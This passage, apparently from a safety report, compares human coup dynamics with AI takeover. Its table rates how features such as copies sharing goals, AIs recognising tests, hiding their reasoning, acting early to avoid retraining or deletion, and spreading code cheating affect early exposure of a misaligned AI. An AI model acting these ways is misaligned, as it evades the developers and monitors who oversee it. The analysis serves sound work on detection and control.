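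OpenAI seems to recognise this problem. It proposes that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits on capability, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal does not set the exact limits.

### The features compared

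The effects in this table concern early exposure, meaning that people discover a misaligned AI before one can take over.

| Feature of human plots | What changes with AI | Effect on early exposure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits may inform | Copies may share goals, though they do not always act alike | Less likely | Weak: mostly argument, plus experiments on cheating |
| Plotters can talk in private | Agents mostly leave written records | More likely | Moderate for current agents; weak for copies that need not communicate |
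| Leaders need many people's help | AIs could replace officials, workers and soldiers | Less likely as they do | Weak: a forecast |
| Rulers can't rehearse a coup to test an officer | Developers can repeat a test many times | More likely, unless the AI recognises tests | Moderate: simulations of 12 models |
| Rulers can't read an officer's thoughts | Developers can read an AI's reasoning and study its internal activity | More likely, unless training teaches it to hide its reasoning | Moderate: several experiments, including one small run at Google |
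| Plotters fear punishment | Developers may retrain, replace or delete a model | Unclear: it may act early or hide minor signs | Weak: models and one simulated case |
| Failed leaders may return | Developers can delete a model, but successors may learn from its failure | Less likely for successors | Weak: indirect experiments |
| Officers join the side they expect to win | Agents copy conduct that others seem to accept | Unclear: easier to notice, but faster to spread | Strong for cheating on code; none for takeovers |
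| Guards watch the army and may rebel | AI monitors can work without power of their own | More likely, if their goals and errors differ | Moderate for catching cheats; weak for catching plots |
| Rulers tighten control after a failure | Developers can pause training and change their tests | More likely, if they keep up with new models | Moderate: one company's response over a few months |
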